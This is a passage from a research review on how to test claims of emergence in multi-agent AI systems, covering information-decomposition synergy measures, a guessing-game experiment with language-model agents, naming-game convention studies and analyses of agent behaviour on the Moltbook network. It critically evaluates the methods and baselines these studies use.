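| Apples grow only if both clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The list of both agents' choices | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) derives the figure of 0.31 bits. Whether the two choices differed is the most that anyone can publish without revealing either choice. No apples grow if the choices differed, and there is a one-half chance that apples grow if they matched. Knowing whether they differed therefore lowers the uncertainty about the apples from 0.81 bits to 0.50, a reduction of 0.31.

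Rauh and colleagues also proved that the decision-based measure cannot be extended to more sources without some parts becoming negative. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no rule is best in general and that researchers should choose one that suits their data and problem.

### A score for larger groups

The number of parts grows very quickly with the size of the group. Two sources have 4 parts, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, so for most groups researchers have to use a summary of it.

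Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, derived one that needs no redundancy rule. The researcher first picks a macro signal V, a property of the whole group such as the number of agents cleaning. The practical emergence score is the information that V provides about its own future, minus the sum of what each member k provides about that future:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next).

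In one example, each member holds a random bit, and V indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd. If V stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, its current value gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. No single member's bit gives any, so the score is 0.53.

A negative score is inconclusive because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every member who has it. If ten agents all hold the same bit and always keep it, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, and it would not reveal any synergy in the group. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that the researcher must choose V in advance. Rosas and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the researcher divides the system into parts, and that with observational data, "causal" in their theory means only "predictive".

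A positive score doesn't show that the members interact, either. Suppose two agents each flip a coin to decide whether to clean, then repeat that choice in the next round regardless of what the other does. The number of agents cleaning provides 1.5 bits about its own next value, and each agent's own choice provides 0.5 bits about that value, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that synergy does not imply any group-level mechanism. It describes work in which variables show synergy when they share an environment but do not interact directly. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds that synergy typically outweighs redundancy in large systems, so finding some in a large group is unsurprising. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025), synergy measured under the minimum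 rule fell as the interaction between simulated random walkers grew stronger.

### Comparing the score with shuffled data

Mutual information estimated from short records is too high on average. For two unrelated fair bits recorded over 20 rounds, chance correlations raise the estimate to about 0.04 bits on average. For a group of ten, the emergence score adds this error once and subtracts it ten times, so ten unconnected agents would score about −0.3.

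Researchers therefore shuffle the data and recalculate the score a few hundred times, then compare the real score with these results, which form a permutation baseline. The comparison can only detect what the shuffle destroys. Swapping guesses between agents within each round removes stable individual roles. Putting the rounds in a new order, the same for every agent, removes the link between one round and the next. But it also removes each agent's own habits, so the two agents above that only repeat themselves would still beat this baseline. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds would keep the habits and break only the connection between agents.

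### Ten guessers and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses, send messages or find out how many players there are.

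Suppose the target is 247. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If all guess 24, it is 240, which is too low. Agents that react identically can alternate between too high and too low forever. To reach 247, they must guess different numbers, for example three guessing 24 and seven guessing 25. Earlier work found that groups of people solve the game by taking on different roles.

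Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to keep halving the range. The persona prompt added an invented biography, such as that of a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. The third prompt kept the persona and told agents to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

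For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and used the group's total error as the macro signal. Besides the emergence score, the study measured synergy between pairs of agents about the pair's own next guesses, and the total information that three agents' guesses provide about the group's next error. Most analyses divided the values into two bins, high and low. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect:

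| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence score above baseline | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents above baseline | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
| Pair synergy with three bins, time trends removed | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.99 |
| Pair synergy with three bins, compared with simple range-halving agents | p = 1.00 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.03 |

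The proportion of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the prompts. But agents took on more distinct roles when given personas, and still more distinct roles when told to think about others.

Riedl also tested whether synergy helped groups succeed. Groups that fail play for longer, which gives them more time to develop patterns and could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore analyzed only the first ten rounds, with a statistical correction for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). The odds ratio for synergy was 27% higher for each additional unit of redundancy. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and complementary contributions.

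### What the experiment supports

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the differences between conditions are effects of the prompts. The firmest result is therefore that a few sentences in a prompt can change how a group's guesses depend on each other.

The evidence that the groups were more than the sum of their parts is weaker. About 3.5% of individual groups beat their shuffled baseline at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The effect is significant when Riedl pools all 600 groups, or just the 200 with one prompt, which suggests a small shift in many of them. But a baseline slightly too low for every group would produce the same result.

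That possibility is serious here. According to the paper's appendix, each corrected score is the original score minus the median score from data in which blocks of rounds were shuffled into the same random order for all agents. Riedl first removed each agent's linear trend over time, which takes out the simplest habits but not all of them. Some corrected scores are as high as 4.9. With two bins, V can provide at most 1 bit about its own future, so the uncorrected score cannot exceed 1, and the baseline for those groups must have been far below zero. A group's uncorrected score can therefore be above its baseline but still negative, and the theory of Rosas and colleagues supports conclusions only from scores above zero.

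The pair measure has a related problem. Its outcome is both agents' next guesses, like the list of two coin flips in the earlier table, so both redundancy rules Riedl used would assign a bit of synergy to two agents that each follow their own habits. The last two rows of results also contradict each other. With one way of removing trends, every condition except thinking-about-others shows synergy, and with another, only that condition does. Riedl reasonably regards the comparison with range-halving agents as the stricter test, but the conclusion then depends on which baseline is right.

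The third prompt clearly increased the information that three agents' guesses provided about the next error, but that total includes redundancy. A third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already provided. Riedl therefore describes the coordination as pairwise alignment and the groups' shared state as redundant. This fits badly with Riedl and Rosas's later statement that such prompting shifts groups towards synergy.

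The interaction result is a correlation, and synergy and redundancy both tend to be high when a pair's guesses are predictable at all. A separate analysis of whether the third prompt improved success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). In four other models, with 100 groups per prompt, personas raised the success rate every time, but telling agents to think about others as well usually lowered it again:

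| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The Qwen agents often got stuck in endless reasoning about whether the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

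Even if the estimates are reliable, the experiment can't show that communication makes a group do more than its members would separately, because the agents had no way to communicate directly. They were connected only through the shared feedback, as agents in Cleanup are connected through the state of the river. The experiment also doesn't show that an understanding of others arose by itself, since the prompt told agents to consider the others' roles and complement them. An agent might follow that instruction without any accurate idea of what the others would do.

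### A proposed standard for claims of emergence

Rosas, who helped develop the emergence score, and Riedl, who ran the guessing experiment, argued in October 2026 that information decomposition should be the common standard for claims about emergence in AI. Researchers, they write, use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions inside a network, for teams of agents that outperform each member, and for people who succeed with AI where neither succeeds alone. Without a shared criterion, nobody can compare or properly dispute these claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

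Some evidence suggests that the measure identifies functionally important components. In language models, removing high-synergy attention heads (components that combine information from different words) hurt performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did.

They also list 14 things that researchers should report, including the choice of parts, outcome and time step; the baseline and what it destroys; and a second redundancy rule from a different family that could disagree with the first. Riedl's own study falls short on the last point. Its two rules, the minimum rule and that of Williams and Beer, give identical results for every outcome in the table of coin-flipping agents, so their agreement is a weak check.

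One of several objections that Riedl and Rosas answer is that simpler measures would do. O-information, for example, summarises the balance of redundancy and synergy among all the variables and, as *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) notes, does not require the researcher to single out an outcome. For the agents' choices and the outcome together, it is −1 in the exclusive-or case and +1 in the copying case. Riedl and Rosas reply that they don't want to replace such measures, and that the decomposition is valuable mainly as a vocabulary for stating what each one captures. This is sensible, but it makes the proposal considerably weaker than its title suggests, because researchers could follow it without ever calculating a decomposition.

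The synergy criterion is more convincing as a call for careful reporting than as a definition. If five agents in Harvest all learn to leave the last apples of a patch and behave alike, each one's actions provide the same information, so there may be no synergy even though nobody programmed the restraint. Agents whose behavior was programmed can also produce plenty of synergy.

### Scripted agents, trained agents

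*Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents Using Information Theory* (Wollstadt and Krüger, 2022) measured the synergy between two agents' actions in a foraging game where some food needs both agents to collect it. The agents followed hand-written rules, and those that aimed for food the two could collect together had significantly higher synergy than those that acted at random or went for the nearest food. The difference was larger when more of the food required both agents. *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory* (Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth, 2023) found a correlation above 0.9 between synergy and the score in Hanabi, though it compared only five rule-based agents. Both studies suggest that synergy can track cooperation, but neither measures whether agents learned to cooperate.

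No published study seems to have applied the decomposition to a group of agents that learned together by reinforcement learning. Researchers have used it inside single agents. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) treated the units of one agent's network as the parts and found, in six single-agent tasks, that a related emergence measure early in training predicted the agent's final reward. *FlowMAS* (2026) uses the decomposition to guide the search for good ways of organising the work in language-model systems.

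The closest work on trained groups, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), measured mutual information between agents in 37 cooperative scenarios. In more than half of the scenarios, agents without memory did as well as agents with it. Coordination often consisted of matching actions within a single step, with little response to what a partner had done before. One of the paper's measures is the information that agent i's history provides about agent j's action beyond what j's own history provides. By the equations above, this equals i's unique information plus the synergy of the two histories, so the measure includes synergy but does not separate it from unique information.

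Cleanup would be a natural next test. Riedl and Rosas list shared rewards as a way to increase synergy and individual rewards as a way to increase unique information, but they cite no experiment for either. Researchers could train five agents under each reward, use the amount of waste in the river as the outcome, and calculate the decomposition for each of the ten pairs. They would need two baselines. Agents that clean at random would show how much synergy comes from the rules of the game, and records shifted separately for each agent would show how much comes from habit.

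## Telling emergent behaviour from scripted behaviour

Synergy describes what a group does but doesn't identify the source of its behaviour. To find the source, researchers have to change a suspected one and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Six sources and their tests

Behaviour can enter from outside the agents' own learning and interaction in at least six ways:

| Source | Example | Test that would reveal it |
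|---|---|---|
| Written code | The hand-written winner of the 2023 Melting Pot contest assigns its river cleaners at step 35 | Read the program, or start the game in a state its programmers did not plan for |
| Rules of the simulation | Apples in Harvest last longer once a beam has removed most of the agents | Put agents that act at random, or by one fixed rule, into the same simulation |
| Reward | Agents in Cleanup send informative symbols because the training program pays them for influence | Train the same agents without that part of the reward |
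| Prompt | Language models take on more distinct roles after an instruction to complement the group | Remove the instruction, or replace it with an irrelevant one of similar length |
| Human operator | A person tells an agent what to post | Log what triggered each action, or cut off the operators' access |
| Memorised examples | A language model has read papers about the game it is playing | Change the game so that the remembered answer is wrong |

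Most behaviours have several sources, so it helps to trace the source of one feature at a time. When a group of agents settles on a common word, the tendency to agree may come from the prompt while the choice of word comes from the interaction. Sources can also be redundant. If agents are prompted to cooperate and their training data contain many examples of cooperation, deleting the prompt may not change their behaviour.

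### Groups that settle on a name

One published dispute involves nearly all of these sources. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents get 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

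The prompt describes a two-player game, shows the agent its last five rounds and tells it to maximise its own points, without mentioning a group. The program also shuffles the list of letters every time, so that the order doesn't favour any letter.

Most of the experiments used groups of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama, and some used groups of up to 200. Groups of every model settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest, Llama 2, which took longer. The winning letter varied from run to run, but each model's groups favoured some letters over others.

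This bias appeared even where single agents seemed to have none. When Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half, but groups of these agents tended to settle on M.

The researchers also planted agents that always used the other letter in groups that had already agreed on one. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

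### Two objections and an answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, disputed the claim that these conventions were spontaneous. They pointed to a line in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list of names down to the matching one after a match. This makes another match on that name more likely, so they called the models' later choices of it trivial.

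Barrie and Törnberg's main objection was that the models may have read about such experiments. They gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. They conclude that a group of models reproducing known results would look just like a group forming a convention. They doubt that new symbols would hide the game, and suggest inventing a completely new game or controlling the training data.

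Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game that acts on one pair at a time. Suppose agents A and B agree on F while C and D agree on J. If each agent keeps using the letter that worked, A and C will fail to agree whenever they meet. Strong agreement within pairs can therefore make agreement across the group harder.

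Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models, five times each, whether the game was against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player, so their advice was about a different situation, and agents that followed it strictly would have left the group divided. The researchers add that a group reciting a fixed outcome would not have given way to a planted minority. They accept that contaminated training data are a serious problem for this kind of research, and that it's hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

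Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), from the same group, gave four models pairs of words such as "her" and "his" in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five rounds (1,365 in all), then simulated groups by drawing choices from these probabilities. Each agent's memory dropped its oldest round when a new one came in, with no pruning, and the groups still agreed in nearly all conditions.

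### What each side has shown

The pruning objection looks weak after the 2026 results, in which groups agreed without any such rule. It is still unclear how much the rule affected the 2025 results. Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the rule and did not deny that it was there, but the 2025 paper describes memory as a plain record of the last five rounds. Its examples include memories in which a failure comes before a success, which pruning would have deleted.

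Agreement is also weak evidence of anything sophisticated, because a very simple rule produces it. Suppose there are two letters, and each agent says whichever its last five partners used most. If 60% of agents say F, the chance that an agent has heard mostly F from its last five partners is 68%. Once 68% say F, that chance rises to 81%, and then to 95%. The rule-based naming game that Ashery and colleagues ran for comparison reaches agreement much as the language models do.

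There is little evidence for the strong form of the memorisation claim, that the models have memorised how the experiment ends and play towards that ending. A model's ability to describe a game doesn't show that it uses the description when it plays, just as its ability to predict an opponent's move doesn't show that it uses the prediction.

The advice to repeat what worked can't produce agreement by itself either. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents kept a letter after one success 99.4% of the time and changed it after one failure 97.3% of the time. If they always did this and ignored earlier rounds, two agents that failed to match would swap letters, and the number using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depends on how the models weigh longer histories.

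The planted minorities are weaker evidence than the reply suggests, because a model that had learned from its training text to go along with its recent partners would also give way to a minority. The size of the minority needed to tip the group is stronger evidence. Experiments with people, which could have been in the models' training text, put the tipping point at about 25%, so a range from 2% to 67% doesn't look like recall of a known result.

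Ashery and colleagues' isolated agents were unbiased only when they had no memory, so the claim that the group's bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents needs care. After a Llama 3.1 agent had chosen M while its partner chose Q, and then Q while its partner chose M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These percentages would have been equal if the agent had treated the letters alike.

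The 2026 simulations reproduce the groups' behaviour from a table of one agent's responses, which confirms that the bias is already present in single agents. Interaction produces the histories that trigger the bias. Sometimes interaction also reverses the agents' initial preference. For example, when Llama 3.1 agents choose between "straight" and "gay", a single agent prefers "straight", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

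In large groups, chance hardly affects which word the agents settle on. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Nobody chose that outcome, but at that size the model and the prompt determine it. Flint and colleagues say that the bias may come from the training text, later fine-tuning or the wording of the prompt, and that they can't separate these. Barrie and Törnberg are therefore partly right, because the training data may well determine which word wins, even if no model is reproducing memorised results of a naming game.

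### Posting intervals on Moltbook

In the laboratory, researchers at least know that no person is typing the agents' answers, but they don't know this on Moltbook, the Reddit-like network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this as emergent behaviour. Security researchers then found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that people could post directly as any agent.

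*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people prompted. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at set intervals to check the site. At first, the instructions for Moltbook set this interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, and a person prompting it would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

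CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval.

For example, intervals of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours give a CoV of 0.09. Intervals of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.4. The study covers 14 days and 55,932 agents, and it classified the 9,838 that had posted at least five times:

| CoV | Interpretation | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
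| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

It then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The agents that started the consciousness claims, Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotion posted at irregular intervals. The agent that wrote the first anti-human post was in the unclear range. The study couldn't classify the first accounts to talk about "my human" or secret languages, but it traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions.

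### How the method can go wrong

An autonomous OpenClaw agent can post irregularly, because it decides at each check whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each check, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as unclear. It would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three quarters of its checks.

The record also contains an outage of about 44 hours, and the only filter the study describes is for intervals of less than one second. An agent with ten intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 has a mean interval of 7.6 hours, a standard deviation of 11.5 hours and a CoV of 1.5. If the outage stayed in the data, every strictly four-hourly agent that was active both before and after it would count as human-influenced. The study's results for shorter windows suggest that this matters. In the three days after the restart,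 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found another disruption inside the same 14 days. On February 5, Moltbook changed its instructions from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that followed its instructions exactly and posted at every check, for two days at the old pace and five at the new one, would have a CoV of 1.1. They also found that 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined acted at irregular intervals, typically less than four minutes apart, which suggests software. Their figures include comments, which the other study excludes.

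Human-directed behaviour can also be mistaken for autonomous behaviour. A person can schedule prompts at regular times, or write a personality file that tells an agent to preach and then leave it running. Posting times don't show who thought of the content, and the study found no link between its timing classes and content that looked prompted.

*The Moltbook Illusion* relies on the outage for validation, because the restart forced every owner to log in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, and the study concludes that human-operated agents came back first. Elsewhere, it attributes the high share of regular agents after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents coming back first. These explanations contradict each other, and the study can't determine which is right because it has no sample of accounts known to be autonomous or prompted.

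The result about viral themes is also less striking than it sounds. If timing had nothing to do with who starts a trend, the chance that none of the four classified originators was autonomous would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The study also searched for keywords such as "existence" and "awareness", and the first post it found on consciousness was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

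People could and did post through these agents, so a viral post isn't evidence of emergent behaviour unless someone can show where it came from. The 15.3% figure shouldn't be read as the share of agents that acted alone.

### Much talk, little influence

Even if every account had been autonomous, the agents might not have influenced each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence much as other researchers test listening. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. If the post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should be more similar to it than the earlier ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change in similarity was about zero, and the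 distribution of changes largely overlapped with that for the random posts.

Another test measured whether agents moved towards the topics and style of their own highly rated posts. Shuffling the ratings gave nearly the same result, so the agents apparently didn't respond to approval. A measure of similarity could miss other kinds of influence, such as a change in how often an agent posts.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted away from their stated personas. The shuffled-ratings test of Li and colleagues would miss this drift unless it led towards the agents' own highly rated posts. Hostile early comments also led to more conflict in the same thread. *MoltNet* also reports that agents converged on the norms of their communities. This is harder to interpret, because agents with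 the same instructions and similar underlying models may behave alike without learning from each other.

Several studies found that conversations were shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts over 40 days and report that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports a reciprocity rate of 4.1%, although it also describes governance and organised religion as developing spontaneously within days. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports 1.1%, but its dataset included only 11.6% of the comments, so it would have missed many replies. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, found that the median post got its first comment after 34 seconds and that few comments got replies.

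Brach and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. But OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so the agents may also have stopped when people switched their computers off.

The lack of conversation may be scripted. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the instructions. Until about March 1, the checklist that agents followed at each heartbeat had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The instructions recommended upvoting good posts, but agents rarely upvoted comments. The share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after upvoting became a step in the checklist. Posts fell by 48% when the instructions added a rule against posting just because time had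 passed.

The researchers call whatever changed with the instructions instruction-driven, and whatever stayed the same, such as the agents' uniform tone, model-driven. This is the prompt test from the table, run on a live network, but without a control group and sometimes with several changes at once. After the new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, the share of threads in which the post's author took part stayed at about 13%. This counts against a purely scripted explanation, but the researchers had only four days of data after the change.

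### A procedure, applied to the naming game

Researchers can combine these tests into a procedure. Tracing the possible sources comes first, since it decides what the later tests have to change.

1. Trace where each feature of the behaviour could come from. In the naming game, the wish to match comes from the payoffs in the prompt, which also reminds agents to examine past rounds. Nothing in the prompt favours a letter. That leaves the choice of letter as the main candidate for emergence, with the model's habits as the main rival explanation.

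2. Run a rule-based null model, a simulation whose agents follow a fixed rule. The standard naming game, given agents with a fixed preference, reproduces the agreement and the strengthening of existing preferences. It doesn't reproduce the cases in which groups of neutral agents become biased or reverse their members' preference. Flint and colleagues take these as specific to language models. However, their own simulation also runs on a fixed table, one that takes history into account, and it does produce them. The fairer null model is therefore one whose preferences depend on the last few rounds.

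3. Remove the ingredient during training. Researchers do this when they train agents with scrambled messages or without an influence reward. For the naming game, it would mean training a language model on text without the literature on coordination games, or using agents that learn the game from scratch. Ashery and colleagues took a smaller step and found the same results in models without fine-tuning, so training as an assistant is not the cause. Those models had still read much the same text. Deleting the payoffs from the prompt is easier, but it shows only what a trained model needs in order to act, not where it learned to do so.

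4. Change the game so that recall does not help. New letters are not enough, because a model can recognise the game from its payoffs. The researchers could instead reward two agents for choosing different letters and penalise them for matching. With two letters and random partners, a group then does best if it stays evenly split. Agents reproducing what they have read about conventions would drift towards one letter and lose points, while agents responding to their payoffs would stay divided. Models have read about games like this too, so a newly invented rule would be a harder test.

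5. Swap the partners. The planted minorities are one version of this test. Another is to move an agent from a group that settled on F into a group that settled on J. If the agent is following its recent rounds, it should switch after a few failures, and if it has a built-in preference for F, it should hold out longer. Groups of mixed models would test the same thing on a larger scale. Choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen groups settle on "her" and GPT-4o groups on "his", though single agents of the two models start with nearly the same preference. A mixed group would show whether either model's habits prevail, but Flint and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.
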